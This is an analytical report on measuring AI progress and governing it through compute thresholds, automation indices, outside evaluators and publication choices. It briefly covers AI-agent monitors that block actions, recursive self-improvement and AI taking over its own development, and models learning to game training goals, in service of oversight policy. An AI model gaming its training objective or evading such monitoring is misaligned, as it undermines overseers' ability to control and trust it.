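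In its next survey on test performance, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April 2026 the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, expected 3.5. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

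The same experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Their record of forecasting AI test results is some reason to think the date is too late, but only weak evidence, because a model can do well on a test long before it can do a whole job.

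### Whether test results make inputs unnecessary

Forecasters can now extrapolate test scores and time horizons directly, so they need compute figures less than they did in 2018, at least for judging individual models. In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Even after they allowed for developer and release date, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Testing a model is therefore a better way to find out how good it is. Training compute also did not indicate in advance that capabilities would start improving faster in 2024.

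But anyone who extends a trend in test results assumes that whatever has been driving it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms depend on investment in compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From these premises, they derive that time horizons must grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute.

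If time horizons double every six months while compute grows 5x a year, then halving compute growth on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2x a year, would mean time horizons double only once a year. Going from eight-hour tasks to month-long tasks (about 160 working hours) would then take 4.3 years instead of 2.2. Using OpenAI's compute projection, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

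The historical data can't confirm this theory, because any two steadily growing quantities have growth rates in a constant ratio, whatever the cause. The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute, and Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as limited. The seven-year delay is therefore quite speculative. Still, compute figures let forecasters see a slowdown coming and adjust, whereas with only test results they would learn of it after scores had begun rising more slowly.

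Tests quickly become less useful for comparing AI models as scores rise. The best score on FrontierMath, for example, rose from 2% to 41% in about a year. Researchers can compare compute over a longer period because a FLOP is the same unit for AlexNet as for Grok 4.

### Something for regulators to act on

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, when there is no model yet for a regulator to test. For this reason, *Please Report Your Compute* calls training compute "a legible lever" for regulation. A public record of past runs also shows whether anyone has trained a model at the planned scale before.

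An agency that applies a compute threshold also has to know how many models to expect. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶ FLOP. They projected that total AI compute would grow 4.1x a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years, then divided this training compute among models of different sizes.

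That last step depended on Epoch's database. Using data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, Kumar and Manning found a stable pattern in which models ten times as large received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. Figures for a few famous models would not have revealed this pattern. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, the largest that year.

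In April 2025, there were about 30 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two with more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A rule that instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year.

The totals may be too low, because the database includes only notable models and misses many smaller ones. They also differ from the number a European regulator would supervise, since some developers won't offer their models in Europe and companies that modify a model may have duties of their own. Even at the low end of the range, an agency staffed for the 30 models of 2025 would have more than three times as many to supervise by the end of 2028.

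## How the figures are used to set thresholds

The number of models above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP matters because both figures appear in law. The European Union and California use training compute to decide which developers must account for their safety work. New York will soon do the same, and the US government did until January 2025.

### Four compute thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Status in November 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Who receives the compute figure |
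|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | in force, with fines possible since August 2026 | notification, risk assessment, incident reports, protection against theft | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | revoked in January 2025 | reports on training plans, security and safety tests | formerly the Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | in force since January 2026 | published safety documents, incident reports to the state | no general duty to report it |
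| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | takes effect in January 2027 | much the same as in California | no general duty to report it |

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely across the European market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it, which can be before training has finished. The developer may then try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results or number of users.

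A developer's technical documentation has to include the model's training compute, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the public can learn which models are on it but not how much compute was used to train them.

President Biden's order of October 2023 also relied on reports to the government. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, how it protected the weights and how the model did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

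Most of the information California requires is public. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when releasing it, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers count their own training compute, and none of these documents has to include the figure, so the state doesn't routinely see it.

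New York's law follows California's closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has the same revenue condition as California's law, which is meant to protect smaller companies, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether it frees them from the cost of complying. Under this condition, a well-funded company that hasn't begun to sell anything could also train a very large model and avoid the heavier duties.

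The laws count different things as training. The preamble to the AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic data, while SB 53 lists the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the teacher model in the earlier distillation example had generated 10 trillion tokens instead of one trillion, the student's training compute would be just over the European threshold with that generation included and about one-seventeenth of the threshold without it.

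### Whether compute is a good enough filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for basing thresholds on compute. More compute generally makes models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can calculate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can partly check it. A high threshold also applies only to a few wealthy companies. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

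Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. They don't claim that it measures risk well, and they say that tests of the model itself should then determine what precautions the developer has to take.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments have chosen are likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and keeps changing, and small recent models often beat large older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) did better than Falcon 180B (2023) with about a fifth of the training compute, or roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP against 3.8 × 10²⁴ by the usual formula. She also points out that developers can improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before answering, neither of which counts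 towards a training compute threshold.

Hooker objected in 2024 that no released model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so the American threshold covered none. Kumar and Manning counted two public models above it by April 2025. Her point about computation during use is stronger now, because reasoning models depend on such computation.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what a law does after applying the filter. A harmless model that the filter picks out creates some unnecessary work for its developer, but a dangerous model that it misses may face no further check. European officials can correct both mistakes, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. California's SB 53 has no such procedure for individual models. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays outside its definition however dangerous it is, although a state agency must recommend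 updates to the definitions each year from 2027. Hooker's objections therefore apply more strongly to California's law than to Europe's, even though California's threshold is simpler to apply.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers less and less capability as methods improve. If methods become 3x as efficient each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. At 6x a year it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that nobody can say with much confidence how long a threshold will remain useful:

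| Algorithmic progress a year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 years |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 20x | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9 months |

The last row uses Scher's best guess for how fast followers catch up. That is probably the most relevant rate here, because a developer who reaches a known capability with less compute is catching up by definition. The first row comes from experiments with very small models and may not hold for large ones.

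Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a threshold can also stop covering models of a given ability much more suddenly. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold a year, it would drop below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ after about 18 months. But GPT-5 matched Grok 4 only a month later, with an estimated 10²⁶ FLOP. Had SB 53 been in force then, an outside estimate that could be several times too high or too low couldn't have shown whether GPT-5 counted as a frontier model.

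Legislators could lower the threshold every year so that it keeps covering the same capability as training methods improve. This makes sense if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which is just as dangerous when models need less compute to acquire it. But training compute at the frontier has grown about 5x a year, so even a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far from the best. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models has to raise the threshold, which makes sense if the main worry is abilities that nobody has yet had a chance to examine.

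Hooker prefers a threshold that changes with the models of the time. Kumar and Manning's version, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would keep the number of new models covered fairly steady, but it would be hard to combine with confidential reporting. If a regulator announced a threshold of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP under this rule, everyone would know that a developer had completed a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and competitors could probably guess which one. Rounding the threshold to the nearest power of ten would hide the exact size of the run but still reveal its approximate size.

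### Anthropic's automation index

Compute thresholds don't detect when methods start to improve faster. Developers now use AI to find better methods, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. So far, most thresholds for AI research automation are ones that developers have set for themselves.

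In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented a prototype of the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

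According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model development tasks, which it collected from its work records for July, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level.

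Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Using a second Claude model as the rater doesn't remove the second weakness, because the two models may share biases. The 26% figure also depends on how the rater distinguishes collaborating from leading. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, so if the rater had placed a tenth of that work one level higher, the figure would have been about 32%.

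The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show how much faster the work goes. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before. Researchers would then need 74% of the original time, making them about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling their speed would require halving the original time. The tasks on which Claude only collaborates have presumably become faster too, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

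Anthropic published two other measurements with the index. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic gave this figure only as a share, so competitors can't tell from it how much compute the company has.

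### Testing whether progress has doubled

Anthropic also has a threshold for the speed of progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, refers to "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic tests for by checking whether progress has continued at twice its earlier pace. It scores its models on its own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index and compares how fast scores have risen recently with how fast they rose before. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, for example, progress has accelerated 1.9x.

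METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check of this test, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is that scores have risen at 1.9x the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall judgement of the acceleration is close to 2x, with a wider range of 1.3x to 3x.

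Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends on how one interprets the test. Ajeya Cotra, who made the Bio Anchors forecast and now works at METR, thinks it has, in a comment that appears in thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and says this figure is also very uncertain. If progress went from 1x to 1.9x and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7x. If the test counts only AI's contribution, Anthropic would narrowly miss 2x on the central estimate, but the interval is far too wide to tell. A single year is also a short time for judging whether a change is sustained.

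METR also notes that the index may overstate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The measurement could also understate future acceleration if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

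METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. To see what this would mean for compute thresholds if METR is right, suppose that Anthropic's training compute grew 5x a year throughout and its methods used to improve 3x a year, so that effective compute grew 15x a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, doubling the pace of progress would require effective compute to grow 15², or 225x, a year. With physical compute still growing 5x, methods would have to improve 45x a year. This calculation is very rough, because the starting rate is uncertain and part of the gain may come from computation during use. But even a much smaller increase would make a fixed compute threshold go out of date faster than a legislature could reasonably amend it.

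### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself a different kind of threshold, a role that AI should be able to fill by a certain date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

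Most of the evidence in the announcement measures use. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents were doing 3.1 working days of work for every day worked by people, whereas before June they had worked fewer total hours than people. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though OpenAI notes that researchers had much more compute than before.

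None of this shows directly that an agent can do an intern's job. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of real research tasks and found that success rates had generally risen since January. But it left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which may well include the more open-ended ones. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half had needed a person to intervene at least once. Interns also need some help, so this doesn't refute the claim. But OpenAI's definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help, so two people could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether OpenAI had reached its goal.

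The announcement also reports that in August OpenAI confined its new Astra model to more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested that it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In the following week, computing capacity for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but capacity for other models rose by 17.2%. This rise made up for about 85% of the fall, so total use hardly changed. A threshold that triggers restrictions on one model may therefore slow work on that model much more than it slows the developer's research overall.

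OpenAI published these changes as percentages, but anyone can use them to work out a figure it did not disclose. If a 17.2% rise in one group equals 85% of a 59.2% fall in the other, the first group must have been about 2.9 times as large as the second to begin with. Astra-class models had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the capacity in these workloads.

### Why outsiders can't check the claims

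An outsider who doubts a published compute figure can compare it with the number of chips, the length of the training run and the electricity supply. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for AI research automation, because the work records, the agents' transcripts and the scores of unreleased models are all inside the company. The company's own models also rate much of this material.

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a document describing that model and its safety tests, gave an acceleration of 1.7x. Infobae reports that METR arrived at a higher figure because it included new models Anthropic hadn't released. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,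 research group says*.

Readers can't check METR's own conclusions very well either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different estimate. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

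### What the letter and Amodei want measured

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives its text and a count of 1,224 signatories. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

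The signatories don't name a figure to measure, but controlling a pace requires some way of measuring it. Their reference to automated development suggests something like Anthropic's index or its test of acceleration. The letter proposes to build on existing work to monitor model releases. METR's evidence suggests that monitoring releases wouldn't be enough, since some of the acceleration at Anthropic appears only when unreleased models are included.

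In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its own employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei says they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic also wants evaluators to monitor its published measurements, including the automation index and the division of compute.

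His second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Embedded evaluators came first because, without them, a company couldn't be sure its competitors were keeping to an agreement.

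By November, Amodei wanted some of this in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits meant to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace progress at the frontier more generally. The Decoder reports that he had already called for mandatory outside testing of AI's ability to automate research, with a government agency able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

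A speed limit on AI progress would require much more precise measurements than are currently available. Suppose a law prohibited progress at more than twice the pace of 2024–25. METR had weeks of access to internal data, and its interval still ran from 1.5x to 2.8x, so the same evidence would be consistent with a company being well within the limit or far beyond it. The legislature would also have to fix the baseline and the list of tests in advance, because a company could otherwise appear to slow down by changing either. A limit on something easier to count, such as the compute available to AI agents doing research, might be easier to enforce, though less closely related to the danger.

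### Embedded evaluators and audits

Anthropic has since put the first step into practice. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October, says that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. This arrangement is separate from METR's study of acceleration, which began earlier.

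Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier while it reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

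Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't share all safety-relevant information with the public, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators are supposed to see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a broader case for the same approach. It proposes a market of private auditors with secure access to non-public information, who would verify developers' safety claims and assess their systems against standards. Companies would no longer be checking their own work, and governments wouldn't have to supply all the expertise.

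The obvious weakness is the evaluators' lack of independence. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations. The companies also choose their evaluators. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL, but the developers it evaluates give it free access to their models, which it needs for its research. An evaluator in that position has some reason to avoid a serious quarrel with developers. A law could reduce the problem by having a public body appoint the evaluators or by limiting developers to an approved list.

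### What has to be public

For a fixed compute threshold, the public needs to know the number in the law and the rules for counting compute, but not each model's exact compute. A regulator or auditor who receives that figure confidentially can check it better than the public could, because they can ask for the parameter count, the number of tokens and the records of chip use. They can then calculate the compute once from the parameters and tokens and once from the chip records, and compare the results.

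Confidential reporting works less well against a developer who wrongly claims to be below the threshold or never reports at all. Public estimates help because they give officials a reason to question such a developer. California could make these cases much easier to detect by requiring developers to state publicly whether each new model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. Competitors would learn very little, since the statement would be the same for a model at 1.1 × 10²⁶ and one at 10²⁸, but employees or outside researchers could challenge a false statement.

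Companies should publish more about their thresholds for AI research automation, at least for now, because the company subject to a threshold usually also defines it and measures the result. It could publish the definition, method and baseline before measuring, so that it can't adjust them afterwards, and then publish the result with an uncertainty range. OpenAI goes further and argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. None of this requires a company to reveal which methods sped up its research.

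The raw evidence could stay with auditors, but one auditor may not be enough when the evidence is as ambiguous as METR found it. A second team with the same access could make its own estimate without seeing METR's, and the public could compare the two estimates without learning any more of Anthropic's secrets. The auditors would need a firm right to publish their conclusions. METR was able to report that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, but only because it had seen the private version and was free to say how the two versions compared.

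## The argument that publication speeds up AI development

Some people who worry about the risks of AI object to publishing even accurate figures on compute, chips and spending, because they think the figures help to bring dangerous systems closer. Their argument has four premises:

1. A published figure tells someone something new.
2. That person then invests more in AI, or works on something more productive.
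3. Dangerous capabilities arrive sooner as a result.
4. The same figure doesn't improve the world's preparations enough to make up for the lost time.

The usual term for this kind of worry, "information hazard", comes from *Information Hazards* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom listed many types without trying to judge how common or serious they were, or how they compared with the benefits of information. His list is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should publish a compute estimate.

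### Who learns something from a published figure

Frontier developers know their own figures, but researchers can still be wrong about trends in their field. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the AI researchers he talked to expected image-recognition methods to have become about ten times as efficient since AlexNet, but he had measured a 25-fold improvement. Developers could learn even more from figures about one another, such as confirmation that GPT-5 needed only a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Investors and officials probably have the most to learn, since they don't work with the models every day.

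A figure can also have an effect when it contains nothing new. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where pointing to a particularly powerful idea raises the risk even though the idea is already public, because someone looking for a way to do harm has many possibilities to search through. He was thinking of an enemy choosing between kinds of weapon, but an investor choosing between industries also has many options to search through.

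A reader raised much the same worry in 2022 in a comment on Epoch AI's launch announcement. The Economist had featured Epoch's data on training compute under the title "The blessings of scale". The reader thought analyses of AI's future could be extremely beneficial, but that getting many people excited about scaling up models could be counterproductive. They wanted to know how Epoch decided what to analyse and how to present it, but didn't claim that the Economist article had done more harm than good.

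An Epoch staff member replied with the organisation's publication policy. Any staff member can object when Epoch announces a plan to publish something. The staff then discuss the objection, and Epoch doesn't publish if they conclude the harm outweighs the benefits. If they can't agree, Epoch asks some trusted partners for advice. It shares some unpublished work privately, case by case.

The staff member recalled three in-depth conversations about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. But in at least three other cases, Epoch dropped a project or removed information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. Epoch seems to have held back mostly because researchers anticipated a problem, rather than because colleagues objected to a finished piece. All this was in 2022, when Epoch was new and very small.

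One weakness of the policy is that Epoch judges the harm of its own work. The policy also gives no method for estimating that harm. Still, it lets the most cautious person on the staff force a discussion before Epoch publishes anything.

The same staff member doubted that talking about scaling would do much harm, because major companies already had huge incentives to invest in AI and such talk was unlikely to make them invest much more. If that is right, a published figure may well surprise readers without changing what anyone does.

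### Whether anyone has invested more because of a chart

Hernandez described how a compute chart could raise investment. He thought the chief executive of NVIDIA or another chip company would know that they could show it to investors as evidence that AI developers wanted more compute. He gave no example of an executive who had done this.

The history of AI training compute offers little evidence that publication speeds up development much. Training compute grew 300,000-fold before OpenAI published the chart in 2018. Hernandez attributed this growth to AlexNet, whose success made it clear that neural networks would have economic uses, and to the returns people saw when they scaled up later systems. People could also scale up quickly because cloud computers and gaming machines that were doing other work could switch to AI almost at once, whereas training a researcher takes years.

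Growth didn't speed up after publication either. Training compute for the largest systems grew about tenfold a year up to 2018, while training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This is only weak evidence that the chart didn't make a large difference, because the two series cover different models and compute might have grown even more slowly without the chart.

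The clearest surge in chip buying came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's training compute, so buyers were responding to what the product could do rather than to a published compute figure. This fits another of Bostrom's categories, the idea hazard, in which a general idea creates a risk even without detailed data. He notes that showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to replicate it. Withholding the compute figure did very little to avoid exciting competitors, because that would have required keeping GPT-4 itself from them.

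Hernandez also recalled two cases in which a calculation or a trend affected people's plans. In about 2013 or 2014, Google worked out that it would have to double its data centres if something like a fifth of searches came in by voice, which made it keen to find a more efficient way of running its speech model. The figure changed what engineers worked on, but it was Google's own private calculation. The other case is Moore's law. People at DARPA, the US defence research agency, could see from that trend where computers were heading, and Hernandez thought that anyone who had known in the 1960s that it would last could have planned investments in basic science 30 or 40 years ahead. Moore's law is probably the best precedent for a public trend that guides investment. But Hernandez was speaking from memory, and neither case shows how much anyone would have spent without the calculation or trend.

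But publishing financial figures does help a developer raise money, though the law requires it anyway. Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares, and some buyers must have relied on the revenue figures.

A published figure could also help developers use their money and effort better, even if total investment stayed the same. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that newer training data saved more compute than newer training recipes. A small developer might reasonably respond by spending more on data. A count of the FLOP used to train a finished model would give that developer much less guidance. Frontier developers probably learn little from either kind of figure, because they run far larger experiments of their own.

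### What a published figure can change in 2026

One reason to expect a smaller effect now is that spending is so large. Capital expenditure by the four biggest spenders is growing 77% this year to $725 billion, or about 0.16% a day. To move their whole spending path forward by one day, they would have to spend about $1.1 billion more this year and proportionately more in later years. Moving it forward by a month would take about $35 billion this year. If total spending were a tenth as large and growing at the same rate, an extra $1.1 billion would move it forward by more than a week.

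Even these amounts may buy less progress than they seem to. Anthropic reported that demand exceeded its available compute throughout the first half of 2026. If factories can't yet produce more chips, some of the extra money raises prices or moves chips from one developer to another. But higher prices encourage companies to build more factories, so a shortage only delays the effect of new investment.

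But an extra $1.1 billion isn't necessarily as hard to find as it used to be. If a report makes every investor willing to spend 1% more, the proportional effect is the same whether they are spending $70 billion or $700 billion. Ordinary investors can now buy Anthropic's shares, and they rely more on published data than private investors in AI developers did. A chart could therefore affect more people's decisions than before, as well as larger sums of money.

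Accurate figures can also discourage investment. Someone who thought AI would keep improving at its fastest recent rate might invest less after reading that the supply of chips is growing half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. The effect of publication on investment depends on whether readers had underestimated or overestimated AI. Expert forecasters have more often underestimated it, which suggests that corrections have mostly raised expectations. But investors may have made different mistakes, and some could already be too optimistic.

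A typical published input figure probably has a small effect on investment. This is a judgement, because the effect would be difficult to measure. A researcher could compare share prices or chip orders just before and after a major publication, but most such publications coincide with model releases, company results and other news.

### How much an earlier advance costs

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, explained in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) why publishing a figure might be less harmful than it sounds, even if it speeds AI up a little. The centre's evaluations team, which later became METR, had asked him to explain his views publicly.

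He was writing about language model agents, and wanted the team to publish its tests and results, descriptions of what agents did well or badly, and even some details of their design. These are outputs of AI development, so his estimates don't transfer directly to figures about inputs such as compute or money.

Christiano argued that progress made now can slow down later progress. If people neglect AI agents for years and then invest heavily in them, they will quickly find many easy improvements. Finding some of those improvements early leaves fewer to find later. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now through better agents would slow it down by half a day later.

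He also thought that an extra day would be worth more once AI systems are very powerful, because many more people will be working on the risks, they will be able to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments will be more willing to act. He guessed that an extra day at that stage is worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more.

Taken literally, these two guesses exactly break even. If *r* is the number of days returned later and *v* is the value of a later day compared with one today, the net gain from speeding AI up by a day is

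*r* × *v* − 1

If *r* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, this equals 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so Christiano called the sign ambiguous. Elsewhere in the post, though, he says the trade would probably be positive, presumably because he thought later days might be worth more than double.

He was sympathetic to values of *r* anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and that range covers nearly every possible conclusion:

| Days returned later | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
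|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

All the results are in days at today's value. If a later day is worth twice as much, acceleration breaks even when it returns half a day later for each day lost now, and any larger return makes it beneficial.

The row for −0.5 illustrates Christiano's point, made in a footnote, that the days returned must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day makes AI arrive a day sooner. If the value is positive for neglected areas such as agents, it must be negative for others. He thought it was probably above zero for improvements in software and "well below 0" for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute. He gave no number for compute, so −0.5 is only an example, but any negative value means that a day of acceleration loses more than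 one day.

His footnote matters a great deal for published figures on chips and data centres. If a chart persuades a developer to buy existing chips earlier, a later delay might offset some of the speedup, because the developer would have to wait for manufacturers to make more. But persuading manufacturers to build more factories adds to the supply of compute for years, and Hernandez's chip executive would be asking investors to fund those factories.

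The argument about agents has also weakened since 2023. Christiano expected that speeding up areas with low investment would gain the most time later, and he had in mind a world that spent billions on scaling models and perhaps only millions on agents. Agents are no longer neglected, as their heavy use at OpenAI shows, so by his reasoning improving them should now gain less time than it would have in 2023. There is also less to gain from trading time today for time later if AI is already entering the period when an extra day is most valuable.

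Another reason Christiano was relaxed about agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. People could read the steps an agent took, and developers wouldn't need to train it towards a measurable goal that it might learn to game. But developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, which trains models towards high scores and is much closer to the kind of training he worried about.

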